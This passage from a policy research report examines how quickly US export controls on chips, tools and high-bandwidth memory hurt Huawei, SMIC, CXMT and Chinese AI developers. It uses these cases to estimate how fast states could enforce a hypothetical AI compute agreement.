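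The rule on subsidiaries has become part of such a negotiation. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the rule's extended suspension to the truce between the two countries. China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months from 10 November 2026, and said this followed from the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). It did the same for its measures against 11 American organisations on a separate list (Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026)). Both governments can now let their restrictions return in January or keep bargaining over them. The American rule has so far been in force for about six weeks and been suspended for almost 13 months.

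### What the fastest cases had in common

The gap in the table that closed fastest involved a single supplier. In October 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. In early November, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China. Officials could do this by writing to one company they already had power over, without defining a new class of goods or waiting for another government to change its law. By then, TSMC had already made millions of dies for Huawei.

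Other rules took effect quickly once governments had decided on them. The 2019 listing of Huawei took effect a day after it was announced, and a coalition of governments imposed controls on Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The rule on rented chips took effect three days after it was filed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, so it had backing from well above the export control office. But the gap had been public for more than a year by then. The time between a rule's filing and its taking effect is therefore a poor guide to how long officials spent deciding to act.

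An AI treaty violation could produce the same urgency if it were as visible as an invasion, because the other parties would have a clear event and a date. A secret violation would probably look more like chip smuggling, where evidence builds up gradually and companies and allies can dispute it. The accused state could also offer talks and keep training while they went on.

Officials would also need to get the rule right the first time. American officials have had four years to correct their first version and are still finding gaps. If a violation takes ten months, probably only the first version will matter. That version might be simpler to write, since a ban on all chips and tools for one country would not need thresholds, but it would still have to address subsidiaries, rented chips and allied suppliers.

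### Is the delay a choice?

There is good evidence that governments could move faster. According to the bureau's notice on subsidiaries, American export control law exempts such rules from advance notice, public comment and any delay before they take effect. The pace also seems to depend on what officials want. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. Officials also chose to leave CXMT off the list and to give companies a month to comply with the memory rule, and both decisions protected companies' sales.

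There are reasons to think the delay is built in. According to CSIS, the bureau has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends on companies to police themselves. It also can't list a shell company that it hasn't found or ban a chip that nobody has designed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that people will get around any single point of control, and that allies need a consistent American position to follow and haven't had one. Commercial interests and retaliation are political problems, but a government facing a great power can't simply choose to avoid them.

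Each argument explains a different part of the delay. Governments mostly choose how long to take between a decision and a binding rule, and they have cut that time from weeks to days when they wanted to. Finding the gaps and getting allies to adopt matching controls have taken months or years under two administrations with very different policies, which suggests that determination alone wouldn't eliminate that delay. After a treaty violation, governments might therefore impose a first ban within days, but goods could keep arriving through subsidiaries and slower allies for much of the following year.

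## How long did the restrictions on Huawei take to hurt its business?

Huawei's quarterly revenue first fell at the end of 2020, 17 to 19 months after the United States put the company on the Entity List. For 16 of those months, Huawei could still get the processors for its best phones from Taiwan. Sales fell within about three months after it lost that supply, so most of the delay came from gaps in the rules rather than Huawei's stockpile.

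### The rules of 2019 and 2020

The listing of 16 May 2019 had little effect on Kirin chips, the processors in Huawei's most advanced phones. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed these chips, but TSMC made them in Taiwan, and the listing did not restrict that production.

Days later, officials issued a temporary general licence, which they kept extending until August 2020. Barrett counted five such reprieves by March 2020. They gave Huawei only limited relief. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the licence let companies keep existing networks running, support phones already in use and deal with security flaws. It was meant to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers, and it didn't cover parts for new phones.

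On 15 May 2020, the bureau applied the foreign direct product rule to chips made to Huawei's designs. TSMC had to stop taking new orders from Huawei and had 120 days to finish the old ones. *Battle Damage Assessment of U.S. Actions Toward Huawei (2019–2020)* (Fairman, O'Saben and colleagues, 2022) explains that this left a gap, because Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed. The bureau closed the gap three months later, on 17 August, by extending the rule to any transaction in which Huawei took part. Only one of the gaps in the last section's table closed faster.

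Factories had until 14 September to ship chips already in production. One company asked for a November deadline to fit a more realistic production cycle, but the bureau refused. Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had already said that production of high-end Kirin chips would end on 15 September, according to Fortune's *The U.S. wanted to starve Huawei of chips* (2020).

### How quickly sales fell

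Huawei's revenue grew by 3.8% in 2020, the slowest rate since it began publishing its accounts in 2005, but fell by 11% in the last quarter. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) describes that fall as the company's first. In the same quarter, its phone shipments outside China were 41% lower than a year earlier.

The decline then got steeper in each of the next three quarters. By the third quarter of 2021, revenue was 38% below its level a year earlier, according to Gadgets 360 (2021). The full-year result implies that the fall eased to less than 20% in the final quarter.

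HiSilicon suffered much more than its parent company, Huawei. The research firm Gartner estimated that HiSilicon's revenue dropped from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, as Che reports in *China’s semiconductor ambitions take a hit*. HiSilicon had supplied 16% of the world's phone processors in the second quarter of 2020. Its share fell to 3% a year later, 0.4% in the second quarter of 2022 and zero in the third, according to figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, in Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*.

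The table measures the lag from the first listing, from the May 2020 rule and from the end of deliveries in September 2020.

| Event | Date | Months from May 2019 listing | Months from May 2020 rule | Months from September 2020 cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First shortage: revenue starts to fall | October to December 2020 | 17–19 | 5–7 | 1–3 |
| Peak damage: revenue down 38% | July to September 2021 | 26–28 | 14–16 | 10–12 |
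| HiSilicon's share of phone processors reaches zero | July to September 2022 | 38–40 | 26–28 | 22–24 |
| Recovery: yearly revenue passes its 2020 level | January to June 2026 | 80–85 | 68–73 | 64–69 |

The first shortage may have come slightly earlier than the table suggests. In August 2020, Yu complained that Huawei's phones had no chip supply, and he expected Huawei to ship slightly fewer than the 240 million it shipped in 2019. But Huawei had briefly overtaken Samsung as the world's largest phone maker only a month before, so any shortage that summer was probably mild.

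The last column would be the best guide to how quickly the parties to an AI agreement could hurt a business like Huawei if they could stop every supplier at once. Huawei's sales began to fall well within the ten months that the hypothetical violation in the first section lasts, though the worst quarter came at about the end of that period. Cutting off supplies would take longer to hurt a violator training an AI model, since its chips would already be installed.

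### What the stockpile did for phones

Huawei had been stockpiling advanced American chips since at least 2018, before any of these rules existed, so by the cutoff it had been preparing for about two years. Its cash flow fell 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion, which Barrett attributes to its rush to buy chips.

Barrett also writes that the stockpile did little to help phone sales, which seems to understate its effect. Without it, Huawei would have run out of new Kirin phones to sell soon after September 2020. Its total revenue fell by only 11% in the following quarter, compared with 38% in the third quarter of 2021, when much less of the stock was left.

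In March 2021, a Counterpoint analyst expected the stock to run out by the middle of that year, but it lasted about a year longer, largely because Huawei made far fewer phones with the chips. HiSilicon's market share had already fallen by four-fifths by the second quarter of 2021, so the stockpile supported only a small business in its final year. Judging the controls by how long the stock lasted would therefore make them look much slower than they were.

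Huawei saved some parts by selling Honor, its budget phone brand, in late 2020. It also bought 4G processors, an inferior substitute, from the American firm Qualcomm under a licence. Under the August 2020 rule, officials were to consider licences case by case if a chip could support only 4G or older networks. The Qualcomm processors kept Huawei's phone business going, but customers who wanted a new 5G phone had to buy from another company. By the third quarter of 2022, Huawei was no longer among the five largest phone sellers in China.

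### Why network equipment lasted longer

TSMC also made the chips for Huawei's 5G base stations, the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. In August 2020, a Counterpoint analyst told Fortune that Huawei would lose the 5G market "very fast" without these chips. But Huawei said revenue from its carrier business, which sells network equipment to phone companies, was stable in 2021.

Huawei's chip stocks probably lasted longer for networks than for phones because networks needed far fewer chips. This is partly inference, since Huawei hasn't published how many chips it held for each product. At the 2019 rate of 240 million phones a year, a stock of 10 million processors would last about 15 days. If base stations needed a million processors a year (an invented figure), the same stock would last ten years.

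How quickly products become outdated probably mattered too. A maker of expensive phones needs a better processor almost every year to compete with Apple, while a network operator may be content with the same model of base station for several years. Huawei also maintained more than 1,500 existing networks, which presumably took fewer new chips than building them.

A secret AI programme would probably resemble Huawei's network business more than its phone business. A cluster of 100,000 processors is very large for AI research, but Huawei shipped that many phones about every four hours in 2019. A state could stockpile chips for such a cluster while buying far fewer than a phone maker does, although AI processors are much more expensive and harder to get.

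### MITRE's assessment of the damage

The most detailed study of the early damage came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Fairman and colleagues applied the military idea of a "battle damage assessment", an estimate made after an attack, to the three rounds of controls from May 2019 to August 2020. They combined eight commercial datasets with public sources. The data covered shipments, company accounts, investments, staffing, patents, donations, online discussion and web traffic. They compared Huawei with its competitors where they could.

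Mexico had the most complete shipping records. Huawei's monthly shipments there fell from 662 in April 2019 to 84 in May 2021, while its competitors recovered from a dip in June 2019. In Indonesia, Huawei's shipments fell from about 2,000 in April 2019 to just under 1,000 in June, partly recovered, and then dropped again after the rules of May and August 2020. Huawei's shipments reached a record low in all eight countries the study examined, and in six of them the low came after September 2020.

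Fairman and colleagues concluded that the controls had severely damaged Huawei's business. The pandemic is a poor alternative explanation, since two other Chinese phone makers increased their revenue in 2020, Xiaomi by 20% and Transsion by almost 50%. The controls did little harm to American suppliers. Of the 22 that depended most on Huawei, only four had lower revenue in 2020 than in 2018. The main exception was NeoPhotonics, which had earned almost half its revenue from Huawei and lost about 40% of its quarterly sales after the August rule.

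The study also found early signs of substitution. Huawei founded an investment company, Hubble, in April 2019, a month before the listing. By the end of 2021, Hubble had bought stakes in at least 55 Chinese companies, 48 of which mainly made semiconductor technology. Most already had products to sell, which suggests that Huawei wanted replacements soon. Huawei's workforce didn't shrink, even as its revenue fell.

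Other findings are weaker. Fairman and colleagues inferred from a lack of chip patents that Huawei wasn't trying to develop its own chip technology. But their patent data covered mainly the United States and Europe, and patent offices usually publish applications only 18 months after a company files them, so many from 2020 and 2021 would have been missing. The shipping data show the number of consignments but not their value. The study also ends before Huawei's recovery. It treats the three rounds of controls together, so it doesn't separate the loss of chips from other problems that began at the same time.

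### Chips, Google and network bans

The first of these other problems began in May 2019, when Google withdrew its Android services from new Huawei phones, more than a year before Huawei lost its chip supply. Phones without Google's apps were hard to sell outside China. Customers in China hardly noticed, because the government already blocked Google's services, and Huawei's share of the phone market there rose by 10 percentage points in 2019 to 36%.

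In 2020, Huawei's revenue grew by 15.4% in China and fell by between 9% and 25% in every other region, according to Converge Digest. A shortage of chips would have hurt sales in China too, so the losses abroad before the autumn of 2020 probably came mostly from Google's withdrawal and customers' doubts about the company. Google's withdrawal can't explain why Huawei later dropped out of the top five in China, but the loss of chips can.

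Google's withdrawal also shows that denying a service can work faster than denying goods. Huawei could stockpile processors, but not permission to put Google's apps on future models. The fall in Indonesian shipments within a month fits this explanation, though importers may also have reacted to the news itself.

Bans on Huawei's network equipment were a separate problem, because they removed customers rather than supplies. According to *Huawei grew in 2020 thanks to China*, the company's carrier revenue was flat that year because its exclusion from some countries' 5G networks cancelled out the benefit of a large 5G programme in China. Such bans can take years to have their full effect. The British government announced in July 2020 that phone companies would have to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, but gave them until 2027.

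The bans explain little of the collapse in 2021, when Huawei's total revenue fell by about 255 billion yuan. Its carrier business was stable and its sales to other companies grew, so nearly all of the decline must have come from consumer products. According to Business Review, the consumer business brought in $74.1 billion (about 483 billion yuan) in 2020, so it lost roughly half of its revenue in a year.

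Part of that loss came from the sale of Honor, whose phones no longer counted towards Huawei's revenue. Huawei blamed the controls for the sale, so it is fair to count the sale as damage to the company. But China still had Honor's engineers and factories, and other Chinese firms won many of Huawei's customers. The controls therefore hurt China's phone industry much less than they hurt Huawei. An AI agreement would need to restrain a whole state, which could move work from a firm under sanctions to one that still had supplies.

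### The recovery

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new Kirin processor that SMIC had made in China. This was 35 months after the cutoff and about a year after the old Kirin stock ran out. Huawei's revenue rose by 22.4% in 2024 and by 2.2% in 2025, when it reached 880.9 billion yuan, as the Deccan Herald reports. That was still about 1% below the 2020 record.

Huawei's 12-month revenue passed its 2020 record in the first half of 2026. Revenue in those six months was 467.8 billion yuan, up 9.55% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). Adding the second half of 2025 gives about 922 billion yuan, compared with 891 billion in 2020. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they show only that Huawei has returned to its old size, whereas its revenue had been growing by 19% a year before the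 chip controls.

Huawei's phone sales also recovered in China. It was again the country's top seller in 2025, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*. Its shipments there grew in the third quarter of 2026 while the market shrank by 15.4% to 57.9 million phones, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026). The Russian news article *Huawei возглавила рынок смартфонов Китая с долей более 21%* (Chernikov, 2026) puts Huawei's share at 21.1%. That is about 12 million phones in China, whereas in 2019 Huawei shipped an average of 60 million a quarter worldwide, including Honor's.

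Huawei's sales abroad and its sales of consumer products haven't returned to their former levels. The table compares 2020 figures from Converge Digest and Business Review with 2025 figures from the Deccan Herald and TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*.

| Revenue, billion yuan | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | 891 | 881 | −1% |
| Consumer products | about 483 | 345 | −29% |
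| China | 585 | 616 | +5% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 181 | 161 | −11% |
| Asia Pacific outside China | 64 | 50 | −22% |
| Americas | 40 | 37 | −6% |

The losses abroad are larger when measured from 2019, before the loss of Google had its full effect. In 2025, revenue in the Americas and the rest of Asia was still 29% below its 2019 level. Huawei made up for these losses partly with new products. Its car technology business, for instance, grew by 72% in 2025 to 45 billion yuan.

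The recovery has also been expensive. Huawei spent 192 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, up from 143 billion in 2021, partly to replace American technology. Research spending rose by another 25% in the first half of 2026, while net profit fell by 36%. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to this spending and the rising cost of components.

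## How long did it take for controls on tools and memory to limit Chinese AI chip production?

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese designer. Its Ascend processors need logic dies, which SMIC makes mostly on foreign machines, and memory, which used to come mainly from South Korea. In 2019 SMIC lost its chance to buy the most advanced lithography machines, but this didn't limit how many AI chips it could make for Huawei until about 2024. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took full effect at the end of 2024 and were holding back production within a year.

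### Why denying tools works more slowly than denying chips

A chipmaker cut off from new tools can keep producing with its old ones, but a data centre that can't buy AI chips stops growing at the first missed delivery. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese chipmakers can also usually anticipate the American rules on tools and stockpile machines in advance. The memory maker CXMT bought several years' worth in 2024 because it wrongly expected to be put on the Entity List. Huawei, which is building its own factories, spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer.

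A factory can also move its existing machines to the chips that matter most. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year with all its advanced capacity, and more than a million with less than a tenth of it. In 2025 SMIC gave only a small share to Ascend dies because phone processors were better business. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still get processors from TSMC, so SMIC could give up much of its phone work without causing a phone shortage in China. A ban on new machines would therefore take a long time to limit production of a chip that had priority on the existing ones.

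Even when a factory runs short, the effect takes months to reach a data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend processor.

### How SMIC managed without the newest machines

SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and SMIC never received the machine. This did little harm at first because SMIC was only starting to sell 14 nm chips, which don't need EUV. (Labels such as 14 nm and 7 nm are names for generations of manufacturing process. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area.)

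The Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. Officials were to refuse licences for equipment needed only for processes of 10 nm and below, and to judge other applications case by case. Most machines in a chip factory work for both older and newer processes, so SMIC could keep expanding. The October 2022 rules restricted American supplies to any Chinese factory making logic chips at 16 nm or finer. By then SMIC had been selling 7 nm chips for at least three months.

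TSMC had also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, in 2018, so SMIC was using a known method about four years later. Repeated exposures on older machines take more time and create more chances for defects. The first clear effect of lacking EUV machines was on quality. Huawei's best phone of 2020 had a 5 nm processor from TSMC, while its Mate 60 Pro of 2023 had a less advanced 7 nm one from SMIC.

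SMIC is still behind TSMC. Its best process in mass production in 2026, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade.

The number of wafers has grown much faster than their quality. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative.

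### Yield and the size of the die

Many of the dies on those wafers don't work. Yield, the share that do, is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI dies are larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, only 12% of dies the size of the largest AI chips would work at the same defect density. The same formula also gives yields for Huawei's two recent Ascend designs.

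| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at the same defect density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kirin phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Largest AI dies | 800 | 12% |

Real yields may be quite different, since the 70% is only an assumption and designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the example, in which the smaller die doubles the share of each wafer that ends up in working chips, helps explain why Huawei made its dies smaller. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whereas the 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, depends much more on SMIC.

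The smaller dies provide less computing power. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100-equivalents and a 950 only about 0.5. This comparison overstates the 910C's advantage, because the 950 supports faster, less precise arithmetic that the 910C can't do. Even so, a company with free access to TSMC would probably not have shrunk its dies by 40% from one generation to the next.

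### The dies from Taiwan

SMIC's shortage of working dies became a problem in 2024, when Huawei wanted to produce Ascend chips in large numbers. Patel and colleagues say that export controls had hampered SMIC and that it struggled to start production. Huawei filled the gap with dies it had obtained from TSMC through shell companies. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million of these dies, while CSIS reported two million. According to Epoch AI, Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers.

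The 910B, an older Ascend, uses one die and the 910C uses two. According to Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, most of them 910Cs. Together, these chips contained roughly two million dies. The TSMC stock could have supplied all of them even if Huawei had ruined a fifth of its dies during packaging.

The stock therefore hid SMIC's shortage almost completely. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, but they also expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. If both forecasts were right, SMIC had enough capacity before the dies ran out, and the missing machines made each Ascend weaker but never reduced the number that Huawei could sell.

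The table counts the lag from the day each measure took effect. For tools, the first shortage is SMIC's shortage of Ascend dies in 2024.

| Measure | Took effect | First shortage | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of EUV machines | mid-2019 | 2024 | about 54–66 |
| SMIC on the Entity List | December 2020 | 2024 | 37–48 |
| Rules on chipmaking tools | October 2022 | 2024 | 15–26 |
| Rule on HBM | December 2024 | 2025 | up to 12 |

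The first three rows describe the same shortage, and there is no good way to separate the effects of the measures. The shortage also depended on demand. SMIC would have run short much sooner if Huawei had wanted a million Ascend chips in 2022.

### The memory stock as a test of the formula

The delay is easier to measure for memory than for tools because Huawei had one large stock and supply from South Korea became illegal on a known date. By the time the rule took full effect, China had 13 million foreign memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each.

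In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that the foreign memory would run out by the end of that year. They expected Chinese factories to make only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also noted that China had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or on orders from TSMC. This suggests that the Chinese government also considered memory the scarcest part.

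Huawei's 2025 output used about 5.8 million stacks, at four per 910B. At that rate, 13 million would have lasted more than two years, until early 2027. But this assumes Huawei started 2025 with all 13 million and wasted none. Epoch AI makes more realistic assumptions.

| Foreign HBM | Million stacks |
| --- | --- |
| Total in China before the rule | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Left after Huawei loses a fifth in packaging | 8.3 |
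| Used in chips in late 2024 and 2025 | 6.1 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.2 |

The last 2.2 million stacks were enough to make 280,000 910Cs and, at the 2025 rate, would have lasted until about June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough extra stock for another 150,000 chips, which would have extended the supply to about September. The forecast that the stock would run out by the end of 2025 was therefore probably six to nine months too early.

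These dates are rough because Huawei doesn't publish its inventory, and the smuggling estimate is particularly weak. Two distributors of Samsung's memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work. Epoch AI treats any unusual rise in the two firms' revenue as smuggling, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls its estimate highly speculative.

Memory limited production well before Huawei's stock of it ran out. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 if it had had enough HBM for all its logic dies, 46% more than the 805,000 they expected. Yet Epoch AI estimated that Huawei still had enough memory for 280,000 more chips at the end of the year. If both estimates are right, Huawei was probably rationing its stock to make it last into 2026.

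### Why Huawei's output rose instead of falling

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Patel and colleagues had written that Huawei wouldn't reach even one million without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The difference comes from the source of the memory for the 2026 chips.

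| Memory in the 2026 chips | Ascends |
| --- | --- |
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Old foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. But the two figures aren't independent, because Epoch AI took its estimate of CXMT's HBM capacity from the research firm that made the forecast. The match is also partly luck, because Huawei can now make the same number of chips from half as many stacks. The version of the new 950DT that Epoch AI expects needs only four, each with more memory than the old ones.

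Switching to slower memory made the biggest difference. Patel and colleagues had mentioned this option but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed a chip for it anyway, the 950PR, which specialises in reading a user's request before the model starts to answer. That work needs a lot of computing power but relatively little memory bandwidth. The 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C, and CXMT was already making enough of the slower memory for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs.

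Without the 950PR, Huawei's output would have fallen slightly, from 800,000 to 750,000. Without the 950PR or smuggling, it would have fallen by about a third, to roughly 520,000. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling when they predicted a decline, so they mainly misjudged Huawei's ability to redesign its product and how long the old stock would last.

For an AI agreement, the type of chip matters more than the total number. Reuters reports that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, is meant for developing models. A state planning a forbidden training run would presumably want the 750,000 chips with HBM, and the memory rule seems to have stopped that number from growing.

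### Prices and Chinese memory in late 2026

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier. Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

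The timing fits the estimate that Huawei's old stock ran out between June and September. But the price of the 950PR, which apparently contains no HBM, also rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, so the controls can't fully explain the increases. All kinds of memory were scarce worldwide. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT's average memory prices rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026, after increases of more than 60% in each of the previous two quarters.

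A better measure of the controls' effect is the gap between HBM prices inside and outside China. Reuters' sources said HBM on the Chinese grey market typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay. A worldwide shortage would raise both prices, so most of that gap probably comes from the ban.

The same shortage has slowed CXMT in replacing the foreign supply because, according to Wang and colleagues, ordinary memory now earns higher margins than HBM. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, or 2%. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, partly because the government wants more HBM for AI. In an emergency, Beijing could presumably order a much faster switch, although CXMT would still need more of the special tools for stacking memory.

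CXMT's technology is also a problem. Its HBM3, the generation that the 950DT needs, slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. At the end of August, Yim relayed a report that CXMT had begun making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E and would expand in 2027. Two months later, according to Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026), CXMT was preparing for regular production even though only 20% to 30% of its output worked. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) puts the share at about 70% for the market leader, South Korea's SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to start two to three and a half times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

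*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM. If a chip takes five months to finish, most of the memory that CXMT started making after July will end up in 2027 chips. Yet Huawei is shipping HBM under its own brand without saying who makes it. Either Chinese factories are further along than the reports suggest, or more of the memory is foreign than Epoch AI estimates.

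Demand for these chips is already high. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Huawei will start 2027 without its stock of foreign HBM, so it will depend on CXMT's progress, smuggling and chips that don't need HBM. The memory rule could therefore do the most damage more than two years after it took effect, unless CXMT improves quickly.

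### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The damage is much larger relative to Nvidia's output than in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, the share is only 6%. The true gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

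Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's manufacturing processes will not improve enough to achieve this, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The 970 should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

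Huawei wants to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV lithography. Export controls don't cover most of the tools that bond the dies together. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of these tools, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Officials may be seeing the next gap in the controls well before the first product reaches the market.

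Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would be even lower, at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei could smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

For an AI agreement with a fixed limit on computing power, Huawei's absolute output matters more, and it is still large. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and at 880,000 a year, Huawei produces that many about every ten minutes. Its output of computing power also seems to have grown by roughly half in 2026, judging by the number of 910Bs and 910Cs it made in 2025.

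### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, replies that China was already trying to build one before the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included chips in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year, while the American chip controls only began to take shape after 2019. Patel and colleagues, who also want stricter controls, agree that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls.

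CXMT's history supports this. Its founder and the city government of Hefei launched the company in 2016, and the city provided 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan, according to Wang and colleagues. Hefei's investment funds stayed invested in CXMT through almost a decade of losses, until its first annual profit in 2025. The company developed its technology using patents and documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and with the help of engineers from several foreign firms.

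But the controls could still have affected the pace of a programme that started early. China could have wanted its own chips since 2014 and still have moved faster after 2019, and there is good evidence that Huawei did. TSMC made Huawei's best chips until the United States stopped this in 2020, and most of Huawei's spending on chipmaking tools came after 2022. Reuters writes that Chinese chip designers benefited from the gap that the controls on Nvidia left in a $50 billion market. Epoch AI adds that the controls push more work onto Ascend chips, which gives Huawei the feedback it needs to improve its software. It also says that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia when they can, so Huawei would probably have had fewer customers without the controls.

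Beijing has also pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and held up imports of Nvidia's H200, so some of the demand for Huawei's Ascend chips would probably have existed even without export controls.

The controls also make self-sufficiency harder. SMIC has the money and engineers for better processes but can't buy the machines. It's less clear how far the controls caused CXMT's problems with HBM, since CXMT had trouble with ordinary memory too. Its yield for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, was only just above 50% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*.

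The controls have probably made China try harder but slowed its progress. So far the slowing seems to matter more, since two years after the memory rule China still can't make HBM in volume. That may change while an AI agreement is in force. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to more than triple between the end of 2026 and 2028. If so, a ban on foreign memory in 2028 would probably cut Huawei's output by a much smaller share than the same ban would today.

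## When did chip controls begin to hold back Chinese AI developers?

Chinese AI developers were complaining of a chip shortage by July 2024, 21 months after the first American rule on AI chips. In an interview that month, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The shortage's effect on Chinese models is still in dispute, because DeepSeek released its most famous models after that interview and Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average.

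### How long a missing chip takes to affect a model

Even after a developer runs short of old chips and the weaker chips that the rule permits, the damage takes time to appear, because the developer would have had to install the missing chips and then spend months building a model with them.

| Stage | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Using chips bought before the rule | At least "a couple more generations" of models, according to Tencent in November 2023 |
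| Buying weaker permitted chips | About 11 months for the A800 and H800 |
| Procuring and installing chips | 6 to 12 months |
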